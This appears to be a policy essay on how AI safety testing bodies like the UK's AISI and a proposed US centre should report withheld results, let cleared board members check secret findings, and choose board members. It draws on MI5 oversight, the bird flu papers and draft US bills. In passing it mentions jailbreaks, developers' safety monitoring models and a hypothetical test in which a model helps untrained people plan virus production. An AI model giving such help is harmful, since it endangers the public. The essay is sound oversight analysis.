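| Outside group | None | None | A consortium, including civil society, which NIST must consult at least quarterly |
| Centre's duty to report its own incidents | None | None | None |
| Yearly funding | $20 million | $100 million | No figure in the clause creating the centre |

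Both House texts require a yearly report that is in effect a plan. It is due within 90 days of the President's budget request, which normally reaches Congress months before the financial year begins. It must describe the centre's goals and the measures for judging its work, but it need not give last year's results on those measures. It must also cover, among other things, staffing gaps, new AI model abilities that could affect national security, and a comparison with foreign competitors. A committee could learn from the report how Chinese models compare with American ones, but not how many tests the centre ran, how many it kept secret or whether it made any mistakes.

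The clauses on publication and consent could also conflict. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish an evaluation, but may not release anything a company has provided unless the company agrees. Test results are the centre's own work, but the centre can often produce them only because a company has provided an unreleased model. The company would have a reason to argue that an embarrassing result falls under the consent rule, and the draft does not settle whether it does.

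The Senate bill is the only one of the three texts that guarantees civil society a role, but its consortium's job is to help the centre, so it resembles an advisory board. The bill's rule on confidential material is stricter than those in the House texts. The company decides what counts as confidential, and only the company and the centre may see it. Read literally, this would prevent an oversight board from seeing the evidence behind a test, even if its members had security clearance.

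The most useful reporting rules in the draft Great American AI Act apply to companies and not to the government's own testers, though they would suit a safety body equally well. A developer that removes material from a published safety report would have to describe the kind of material removed, justify the removal and keep the original for at least five years. It would have to report critical safety incidents to the centre within 15 days, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any that put people in imminent danger. Large developers that significantly changed their safety procedures would have 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

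None of these texts had become law by early December 2026. Members introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was 29 to 0. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, split their draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December.

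The rules for developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators introduced S. 3952 in February and referred it to the commerce committee. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

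### ARIA's reporting rules

Unlike AISI and the US centre, the British research funder ARIA has its own Act, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. The Act provides good financial oversight by requiring ARIA to produce a yearly report and audited accounts for Parliament, and to give ministers information when they ask for it.

The public has fewer rights because Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request documents from public bodies. Ministers argued that handling requests would burden a small agency meant to move quickly. People can still ask ARIA's parent department for papers the department holds, but not for papers that only ARIA holds. The Act does cover AISI, because it is part of a government department, but AISI can refuse requests on grounds such as national security.

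The row over Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic shows the limits of yearly reporting, because it began and ended between two reports. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah had to ask what assessment the government had made before agreeing that Clifford could stay. Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessment, and complained that nobody had told his committee directly that Clifford had resigned. A funder's list of triggering events should therefore include any new outside job for a senior member, to be reported to the board before the member accepts it.

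### Testing the duty: AISI's access to American models

The dispute over AISI's access to American models in autumn 2026 is a good test of a duty to report refusals. As late as 16 June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release. But there had already been a sign of trouble on 2 June, when President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme giving the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

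The public learned from the Financial Times that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. When ITPro asked for a response for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the newspaper's story. Burnham's reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, was about AI's risks and benefits in general.

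Parliament did get a direct answer that month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said in his letter to Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the US had received the model, according to ITPro.

Later in September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but in its public statement the government mentioned only close cooperation. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that testing was under way and said that the government had spent several weeks working "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build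 machines that serve us*. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

AISI must have known by 1 September that it would not test Mythos 5.1 before release. Under the duty suggested above, the public would have learned this the same day and an oversight board by 8 September. The gain for this model is modest, because de Zoete told Parliament within weeks anyway. The White House's request matters more, because it affected two leading developers and journalists made both the request and its withdrawal public.

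The duty to report should apply whenever AISI has not received access it asked for or would normally get, whatever the reason. If it applied only when a developer refused access, AISI could say that OpenAI had not refused anything and was merely waiting for the White House. The duty should also cover delays, since a model that AISI receives 30 days late may already be on sale.

AISI does not need to test every model, and de Zoete could reasonably argue that some updates are too minor. He wrote that AISI tests models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. To keep this argument from becoming an excuse, AISI could publish a yearly list of major models released without its testing, which outsiders could check against developers' announcements.

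The best argument against prompt publication is that ministers were negotiating with the White House, and a public complaint might have made agreement harder. That risk is real, so the safety body should tell the board first and the public only when the model is released. In this case, though, newspapers published the story and AISI regained access within weeks, so publicity at least did not prevent a settlement.

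MPs also had a use for the information, because Byrne's committee was then finishing its inquiry and deciding whether voluntary access to models was good enough. For much of that time, the committee relied on newspapers to learn whether the access still existed. Its November report listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

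### A worked year

Suppose a safety body carries out 30 evaluations in a year. By the end of the year it has published 22, delayed 5 and withheld 3. It found a serious weakness in a model in 4 of the published evaluations, 3 of the delayed ones and 2 of the withheld ones.

The public report describes the 22 published evaluations. If it gives no totals, a reader will probably assume that these were all the evaluations and calculate that 4 in 22, or 18%, found a serious weakness. The true figure is 9 in 28, or 32%, counting both published and unpublished evaluations but leaving out two unpublished ones that have no usable result yet.

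This gap can appear without anyone acting in bad faith. A serious weakness takes longer to fix than a trivial one and is more dangerous to describe, so the worst results are the most likely to stay unpublished. The public report should therefore always give the total number of evaluations and the number held back for each reason.

The board's report covers all 30. For each evaluation it gives the model, the question the testers asked, the result, any changes the developer requested and whether the testers accepted them. The board also receives the withholding log, which has one entry for each of the eight unpublished evaluations:

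| Entry | Status | Reason | Who decided | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Delayed | The developer is still fixing a serious weakness | Head of safeguards testing | 30 days |
| 4 | Delayed | The developer has not yet released the model | Director | Day of release |
| 5 | Delayed | Staff are repeating a test that gave inconsistent results | Chief scientist | 60 days |
| 6 | Withheld | The result could help someone make a biological weapon | Director, on security officials' advice | 12 months |
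| 7 | Withheld | The developer refuses to let the body publish a serious weakness | Director | 6 months |
| 8 | Withheld | Staff found a mistake in the test | Head of the team that ran it | 30 days |

Entry 8 should worry the board most. The person who decided not to publish the result was responsible for the test. The mistake in the test may justify withholding the result, but hiding the mistake itself is hard to justify. The board could recommend a short public correction, particularly if the team had already published results from the same test on other models.

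Entry 7 is harder. The body might lose access to the developer's next model if it published anyway, but always giving way would let developers control which of their failures the public hears about. The board could start by asking whether the same developer had refused before. For entries 1 to 3, it could ask how long the fixes took and whether people were using the models in the meantime. Entry 6 looks the easiest to justify, but board members might need security clearance to check it.

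A public version of the log could leave out the models' names and still show each entry's status, reason and review date. Someone who read only the 22 results would miss the higher rate of serious weaknesses, the developer's veto and the faulty test. The public log would show that all three existed, although readers would still depend on the board to judge whether each decision was right.

The closest legal model for the log is the rule on removed material in the Great American AI Act draft, which requires a reason for each removal. The log also records the name of the person who decided, so that the board knows whom to question, and a review date, because a temporary delay can otherwise become permanent by default.

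### Does more reporting mean less testing?

Writing reports takes staff time away from testing, and the US centre in particular has few people to spare. Obernolte's bill includes $20 million a year for the centre, double its 2026 budget, but he called even that "insufficient" for its many responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also proposed an amendment to remove the draft's cap of 15 on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew it.

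A rough estimate suggests that reporting would take little of a large body's staff time but a noticeable share of a small one's. Suppose that in the worked year staff spend half a day recording each evaluation, ten days on each of four quarterly reports, 40 days on the yearly report and five days on each of six triggered reports. The total of 125 working days is about 0.6% of staff time for an organisation with 100 technical staff, like AISI, and almost 4% for a team of 15. These figures are guesses, but even if the real ones are twice as high, AISI would lose little more than 1% of its technical staff's time.

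Reporting is a more serious burden during an incident than the average suggests, because the people best able to write the report are also trying to stop the damage. The first notice should therefore be a few lines long, with a full account weeks later. Testers can also save time by keeping one record of each evaluation and using it to prepare all the other documents.

Some of the time could come from cutting back on less useful reports. The draft Great American AI Act would require the US centre to assess energy generation, the supply of computer chips and the state of international competition every year. Each is a substantial research project, and other agencies already study these subjects. A list of the centre's own tests would take far less work and would give Congress more information about the organisation it funds.

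A board should be able to cancel reports as well as request them. If nobody has used the staffing figures to make a decision for two years, the safety body should stop compiling them.

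## How can a board check work that is secret?

A board would learn from the withholding log that a safety body has kept a result back, but some members have to read the result itself to judge whether the body was right. Anyone who objects to this may be protecting a company's secrets, a dangerous recipe or an intelligence source. If a board labels all of these "sensitive", it will probably apply the strictest rule to everything.

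### Three reasons for secrecy

Company confidentiality protects a developer's commercial interests and the workings of its safeguards. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI access to its internal safety monitoring models, and Anthropic let British and American testers examine a system it uses to find jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The developer owns this kind of secret and can agree to release it. Such secrets also tend to lose value as products change, so the remedy is to get the developer's consent or to wait. The wait can be short. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

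Hazardous technical detail is different because the developer's consent does not make it safe to publish. If a model corrects a mistake in someone's plan to grow a pathogen, the transcript is dangerous whoever agrees to its release, and it may still be dangerous in ten years. The safety body can redact the steps and still publish that the model helped, and how often.

National security secrecy protects what a government knows and how it found out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in AISI's founding paper that only governments can run some tests, because those tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. For example, a question put to a model might come from an intelligence report on what a terrorist group has tried and failed to do. An outsider could not tell which words would expose the source, so the remedy is clearance, the official vetting that lets a person read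 classified material.

A single test report can contain all three, so officials should give a separate reason for each cut. Otherwise they could label a company's embarrassing result as national security, and no member without clearance could challenge them.

### What AISI's staff and developers have agreed

AISI's staff work under "strict non-disclosure agreements", according to a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in September 2026. The terms do not appear to be public. British employment law voids any clause that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act is not protected. An employee who thought AISI had suppressed a classified result would therefore need someone they could lawfully tell, and a board member with security clearance could be that person.

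The terms of the voluntary agreements with developers do not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delay or veto publication, or whether AISI may show a developer's information to anyone outside government. An oversight board could not do its job unless AISI had that permission.

A safety body should name the board as a permitted reader in every new agreement with a developer, with the same duty of confidentiality as staff. A developer might reasonably object to a particular member, such as a professor who advises a competitor, and recusal would deal with that. If the developer objected to the whole board, the safety body should report this as reduced access.

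The draft American AI Security and Innovation Act would go further in protecting companies. The House of Representatives text would exempt whatever developers give the US centre from freedom of information requests, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate those developers' related activities. This would encourage companies to be candid with testers, but if a board found evidence of a serious fault in those files, no regulator could act on it.

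### Who has the last word on a cut?

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has a detailed procedure for deciding what the public may read. Its nine members, all MPs or peers, oversee MI5, MI6, GCHQ and related parts of government, and take evidence in private. AISI is not on the committee's published list of organisations it oversees.

According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the agencies first check a draft report for factual errors but cannot change its opinions. They then ask for redactions and must show what harm publishing each passage would cause. If the committee rejects a request and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The published report marks each cut with asterisks.

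The Prime Minister reads the report last. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, it must leave out anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting the committee, considers harmful to the agencies' work. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten working days, but the law sets no deadline.

The early stages would suit a safety body well, because anyone who wants text removed has to justify it and readers can see where it was removed. But the last stage would be a poor fit, since it could let a minister remove criticism of an organisation the minister runs.

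A dispute in 2026 suggests that a government can do without this veto. Parliament had demanded papers about Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, and wanted the Intelligence and Security Committee to handle any that might harm national security or international relations. The committee and Cabinet Office officials then discussed at length who would have the final say. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) records that officials conceded in writing on 26 February that the decision was the committee's alone and that the Prime Minister could not overrule it.

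By May the committee had made its final decisions on 337 documents, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*. But it complained that the government was also cutting personal data and junior officials' names "far too broadly", on grounds that Parliament's motion did not allow. An oversight board with the final say only on national security could face the same problem with commercial confidentiality, so it would need the power to rule on every kind of cut.

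### How experts and judges examine secret systems

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, checks whether MI5, the police and about 600 other public bodies use surveillance powers lawfully. Judges seldom know how a complex database copies and deletes files, so the commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and engineers. Panel members accompany inspectors, help them phrase technical questions and explain the answers to them. The panel's advice "cannot constrain any decision" of the judges, according to the *Technology Advisory Panel* page from the commissioner's office (IPCO).

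In February 2019 MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that one of its computer systems might be breaking the rules on copying and destroying personal data. Inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes how a panel member helped them interview the engineers. MI5 changed its procedures and the technology. In October the commissioner declared the system fit for purpose in IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019), but the public did not learn what the system did.

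The inspection was thorough but late. A tribunal later found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019, according to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2023). The tribunal also found that home secretaries had acted unlawfully by approving warrants without asking enough questions. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that MI5 knew of some of the problems by 2015 or 2016 but did not tell its overseers.

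Congress gave the five members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board a right to see agencies' relevant records, including classified ones, when reviewing counterterrorism programmes. Members and staff hold security clearances, and the board must publish as much as it can without revealing classified information. In January 2014 the board reported, by three votes to two, that the National Security Agency had no proper legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The majority found no terrorism investigation whose outcome the programme had changed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

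That board could publish its most damaging conclusion because the conclusion was a judgement about the secret files that did not reveal their contents. But the board began reviewing the programme only after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. The board also needs members to use its right to read files, and the President removed three in 2025.

Both cases suggest that finding the problem is harder than getting permission to examine it. The board should therefore use the safety body's list of tests to choose for itself which files to open. It could read every unpublished result (only eight in the example year above) and a few published ones picked at random, so that staff cannot prepare those files in advance.

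### When a fact check removes a true finding

Overseers usually let an organisation correct a draft before publication. In the recent case of "Agent X", an MI5 informant whom the BBC was investigating, this led the commissioner's office to delete an accurate finding.

MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny that anyone is an informant. After an inspection in 2022, the commissioner's inspectors concluded that MI5 had broken this policy by telling the BBC about Agent X's role. MI5 saw the draft in February 2023 and firmly denied the finding. The commissioner asked for records made at the time, but MI5 had none. It instead repeated its assurances and supplied evidence it had prepared for a court case. According to IPCO (2025), the office then removed the finding but kept its criticism of MI5's poor records.

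MI5 later admitted that the inspectors had been right. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes serious and systemic failures, including a false account that persisted while people in MI5 knew the truth. MI5 apologised and began a programme of changes.

A safety body is less likely to need lies of this kind, because it does not run informants. But its staff could misremember why they dropped a test. The board should delete a finding only when the body produces a record made at the time. If it has no record, the report should give both accounts.

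### The bird flu papers

A dispute over two scientific papers in 2011 and 2012 is the closest precedent for a dangerous AI test result. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advised NIH on research that others could misuse, read the full manuscripts before publication.

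In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions of the H5N1 studies without the details that would let someone copy the work. Selected scientists would get the full version, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

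The board met again in March 2012. By then the authors had revised both papers, and the World Health Organization had advised publishing them in full. Members also received unpublished data on the virus and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The NIH accepted the advice, and both papers appeared that year.

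NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the disagreement without giving instructions for making the virus. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The minority believed Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term, and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the data.

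New evidence is a good reason to change a decision, even if the reversal can look like weakness, and the board explained the change in public. It is harder to know how much the diplomatic pressure mattered. The original compromise also had a practical flaw. In March, the board was still calling for a workable way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. A safety body should set up a way to do this, with a list of vetted researchers, before it has a result to share.

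The board also noted that it is too late to deal with a danger once a manuscript is ready for publication. For AI tests, this means agreeing before the test starts on what the body will publish, while nobody yet knows whom the result will embarrass.

### Following one dangerous finding

Suppose a safety body recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and asks each to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half use a new AI model and half use a search engine. Expert graders pass 14 of the 20 plans made with the model and 5 of the 20 made with the search engine. The table shows one way to handle the result. The independent reviewer, similar to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, would be a judge with security clearance and a technical adviser.

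| Step | What readers receive | Who may cut text | Who can appeal to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test team, on the first day | The complete record | Nobody | Not needed |
| Cleared subgroup of the board, within a week | The complete record, including the plans | Security officials, but only to hide an intelligence source | The subgroup |
| Full board, within a month | The method, scores and disputes, without the plans | The subgroup | Any board member, or the safety body |
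| Public summary, after a fix or 90 days | The main result and the board's judgement | The board, on request; a minister, for national security only | The board, the safety body or the developer |
| Fuller release, after 12 months | Everything that no longer needs protection | The same people, who must justify each cut again | The same people |

The subgroup might consist of a biologist, a specialist in testing AI and someone from civil society. The biologist has to read the plans, because the graders may have passed some that would fail in a real laboratory. The bird flu board split over a similar question, which nobody could have answered from a summary.

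Members without clearance can still make many checks that don't require knowing how to grow a virus. A statistician on the full board could calculate that, if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. An ethicist could ask whether 90 days is too long to wait when the public is already using the model.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared names for different levels of access to models. A board could use similar levels for documents, so that staff can see from a file's label who may read it.

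The public summary would report that a model gave untrained people substantial help with planning a biological attack, that the developer had strengthened its safeguards and that testers had confirmed the fix. It would mark each cut, give the reason for it and record any dissent. If the developer had not fixed the problem after 90 days, the board might leave out the model's name, because an attacker could otherwise learn from the summary which model to use.

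This timetable works badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies, so waiting for a fix achieves little. The subgroup would have to decide whether a warning would help defenders more than attackers.

After a year, the body could probably release the model's name, the full scores and any changes the developer asked for. The plans might stay secret indefinitely. If a government refuses to let a judge overrule a minister on national security, the minister should at least have to sign each cut, answer within ten working days and leave a visible gap in the text.

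### Does clearance silence the critics?

One objection to this arrangement is that the government grants the clearances, so it can exclude its toughest critics. Those it clears must keep what they read secret. A civil society member could end up lending credibility to decisions they privately oppose.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. According to Computer Weekly, MI5 complained that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with secrets, and the Home Office refused him clearance. A court found the refusal unfair, but the office had already abandoned the appointment. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel join only by invitation, after the most intrusive level of vetting, and in 2025 half of them had backgrounds in defence or intelligence.

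Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee may publish what they hear in private only in a report that the Prime Minister sees first, unless both sides agree that disclosure would do no harm.

Only the subgroup needs clearance, so the government cannot veto the board's other members by refusing them clearance. This safeguard works for most of a safety body's work. It is weaker for the worst findings, which are the most likely to be classified, so the civil society seat on the subgroup is the most important one to secure.

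Another reply is that a rejected candidate could appeal. Kind's case supports this only in part, because he won in court and still did not get the job. An appeal would have to be quick, and the rules should exclude past criticism of the government as a ground for refusal. The board should also keep the seat empty until the appeal ends, and state publicly that it is empty. Otherwise officials could wait for a more agreeable candidate.

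People can disagree in public without revealing secrets. The six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper explained why, and so did the two dissenters on the American privacy board. Cleared members should have a right to publish a short dissent, cut only for the three reasons above. Readers would still have to take some of the dissent on trust, but they would know that someone who had read the file objected.

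Muffy Calder, who chairs the Technology Advisory Panel, argues that it works well because the agencies and their overseers trust each other, and that more formality would only make it bureaucratic. The panel has legal powers to demand information but has never used them. Good relations probably do help engineers speak freely. But trust is not enough, because in the Agent X case the commissioner's office relied on what MI5 told it, which was false.

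If the government refuses to give any outsider a security clearance, the board should state in its annual report how many classified results it could not examine and that it cannot vouch for them.

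## Who should sit on the board, and who should choose them?

A board with about a dozen seats cannot include an expert on every subject a safety body studies. The virus-planning test alone would need a biologist, a statistician and an ethicist. Whoever appoints the members therefore partly determines which mistakes the board will notice.

### What each kind of member would notice

Suppose a safety body has 20 testers, four of whom study bias, for example by checking whether a model ranks a job application differently when only the applicant's name changes. The director wants to move all four to tests on biological weapons, much as ministers narrowed AISI's remit in 2025. The board has to say publicly whether the director's reasons are good.

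A machine learning researcher on the board could check whether the bias work is as separate from other testing as it looks. Bias testers change one detail of a prompt and compare the answers, and the same method would show whether a model's safeguards are weaker in Welsh than in English. Losing the bias team might therefore weaken other tests. But researchers can be too fond of technically interesting problems.

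Someone who has worked in drug safety or nuclear power would probably worry about stopping all monitoring of a common harm to concentrate on a rare one. They might suggest keeping a small set of bias tests, so that a sudden change in a new model would still show up. Their experience could also mislead them, because drugs and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

An ethicist cannot settle which risks a safety body should put first, but can show the board which assumptions that decision depends on. Suppose the director says that biological weapons matter more than bias. An ethicist would ask whether that judgement rests on the number of people likely to be harmed, the fact that deaths are irreversible, or a special duty of governments to prevent attacks. Biased hiring is close to certain and falls on particular groups, whereas an attack is unlikely but could affect anyone.

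The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect discrimination, so a lawyer on the board would ask for a document showing that officials did this before deciding. But the lawyer may lose interest once the decision turns out to be lawful, even if it is unwise.

Civil society groups hear from people the tests may have missed. A charity that advises rejected job applicants could bring cases unlike any in the test set. It would also ask who will take over the work, as the Ada Lovelace Institute did in 2025. But it might struggle to accept that another cause deserves the four testers more.

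A recruiter who uses the software every day knows only a few workplaces, but may know that managers there never look past the first ten names. In that case, a small difference in ranking decides who gets an interview, and a test that reports average scores would make the problem look trivial.

Finally, a lay member with no stake in either subject can ask questions that everyone else thinks are too obvious, such as what four more people would do about biological weapons that the other 16 cannot.

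### Expertise first or representation first?

People who put expertise first argue that a board exists to find mistakes, and that members who cannot find them provide false reassurance. The safety body's staff will always know more about their tests than outsiders do, so they can easily steer non-experts towards the questions they want to answer. Even the inspectors who examined MI5's computer system needed a technical adviser. A board of delegates may also start to bargain, with each member defending one group's interests and nobody defending the accuracy of the test, in which everyone has the same interest whatever their politics.

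Opponents of this view point out that many of a safety body's most important decisions are not technical. Choosing which risks to test, or how long to wait before warning the public, means deciding whose safety comes first, and knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority to decide that. Brown warned in *Fairly Balanced* (2008), a study of American advisory committees, that treating political questions as scientific ones hides the need for public debate and makes conflicts harder to resolve.

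Experts in a small field also tend to share teachers, funders and employers, so they may all miss the same thing. This is a particular problem in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, industry pays for so much AI research that the field favours commercial uses over the study of effects on society. The pool of senior people is also small. For example, Yoshua Bengio, one of AISI's original advisers, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

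Both sides are right about different decisions. In the withholding log described earlier, the faulty test was a matter for experts, the decision whether to let a developer veto publication was not, and the biological weapons result needed both expert and non-expert judgement. The question is therefore how many seats each kind of judgement needs. One good statistician adds a great deal to a board, but a fifth adds little. A board can also hire a specialist for a month to examine one file, but it can't gain the public's trust in its choices that way.

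This favours setting a minimum number of experts and giving most of the other seats to people with different experience. The minimum should be more than one, because a lone expert may be wrong and nobody else on the board would know.

### Do lay members change decisions?

The evidence on who should sit on an oversight board is thin. American rules require every committee that reviews research on people to include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one from outside the institution. Sengupta and Lo (2003), in *The Roles and Experiences of Nonaffiliated and Non-scientist Members of Institutional Review Boards*, interviewed about 30 of these members. Most were positive about the work overall, but many had felt intimidated by the scientists or had been treated disrespectfully. Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical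 Institutional Review Boards*, observed committee meetings and found that community members generally took less part in the discussion than scientists did. Neither study can show whether a committee would have decided differently without such members.

Juries provide stronger evidence that one person can change a group's decision. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examined more than 700 trials in Florida, where chance largely determined who was in the jury pool on a given day. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but this gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

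This applies only partly to an oversight board. The study was about race, not expertise, and a criminal jury must usually be unanimous, which gives each juror much more power than a lay member has on a board that decides by majority. American drug advisory committees typically have about a dozen members, including one voting consumer representative, whose vote decides the result only when the others are almost evenly split. The biosecurity board's 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper, for example, would have stood even if two members of the majority had changed sides.

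Research on drug committees has concentrated on members' financial ties, so it is hard to know how often consumer representatives persuade their colleagues. An oversight board could take simple steps to help its lay members do so. It could appoint them in pairs, so that neither is the only person in the room who doesn't follow an argument, and make a lay member the lead reviewer on some files. The right to publish a dissent would also help, because it gives the majority a reason to answer an objection that it could otherwise outvote.

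### Whom does an ethicist or a campaign group speak for?

Ethicists are not elected, and they disagree with each other about most hard questions. An ethicist's role on the board is therefore to contribute arguments, and they cannot claim to speak for the public. The board should judge those arguments as it would anyone else's, and should not treat the ethicist's approval as proof that a decision is ethical.

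A campaign group has a better claim to speak for others, but it is often unclear whom it speaks for. A trade union's members elect its leaders. A charity for benefit claimants may know their problems well, but the claimants did not choose it and its donors may have different views. Before giving a group a seat, the people choosing the board should ask who can remove the group's leaders and who funds it.

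Some members of US federal advisory committees serve as experts and others represent an interest. Brown found that officials assess the experts on their professional competence and the representatives on their political interests, so they can overlook an expert's politics and a representative's competence. Officials review the experts for conflicts of interest but not the representatives, because representatives are appointed to speak for an interest. In 2004 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that some agencies had appointed people as "representatives" of their field of expertise, which exempted them from the review. An oversight board's appointment letters should therefore state whether a member speaks for a group, and every member should declare their interests either way.

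Google found in 2019 that it may not be enough to state that board members do not speak for their institutions. On 26 March it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that members did not speak for their institutions.

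Many of Google's staff judged James by her institution and her public statements anyway. On 1 April a group published an open letter calling for her removal over what they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views, Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* describes a second contested choice, Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. Thousands of employees had earlier protested against Google's work on military drones. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council, and Google closed it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

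There was a case for appointing a conservative, because many people share James's politics and a council without anyone like her would have had trouble claiming to reflect the public. But none of the eight members came from an organisation for transgender people or migrants, so the people who felt threatened by her appointment had no obvious advocate on the council. Google also announced the council and its members on the same day, so it could respond to an objection only by dismissing someone or abandoning the council. If it had published a shortlist first, it could have added members or changed its mind much more easily.

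A government board would be harder for the safety body's staff to bring down, because they would not control its membership. But it would face the same argument about who belongs on it.

### Two rules about balance

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Agencies that set up a committee by choice must also write a plan for achieving this balance, as the GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011) sets out. The balance requirement does not list the points of view that count, and courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce it. Walters's *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* examines this disagreement.

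A judge enforced the fair-balance requirement in 2026. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and chosen replacements himself. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of his appointees. The judge found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). According to AJMC's (2026) account of the ruling, a committee of non-experts could not reflect the range of views within the relevant science.

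This reading favours expertise because it requires balance among people who understand the subject. It suits a committee that decides whether a vaccine works, but would be too narrow for a board that also has to judge priorities.

By early October the committee had not met since the ruling that blocked the appointees, and had cancelled two meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Some of the appeal judges also doubted that Murphy had explained why blocking the appointees was justified. A safety body could operate for months without oversight while a court considered a similar challenge. It would be better for someone independent to check the board's balance before the appointments take effect.

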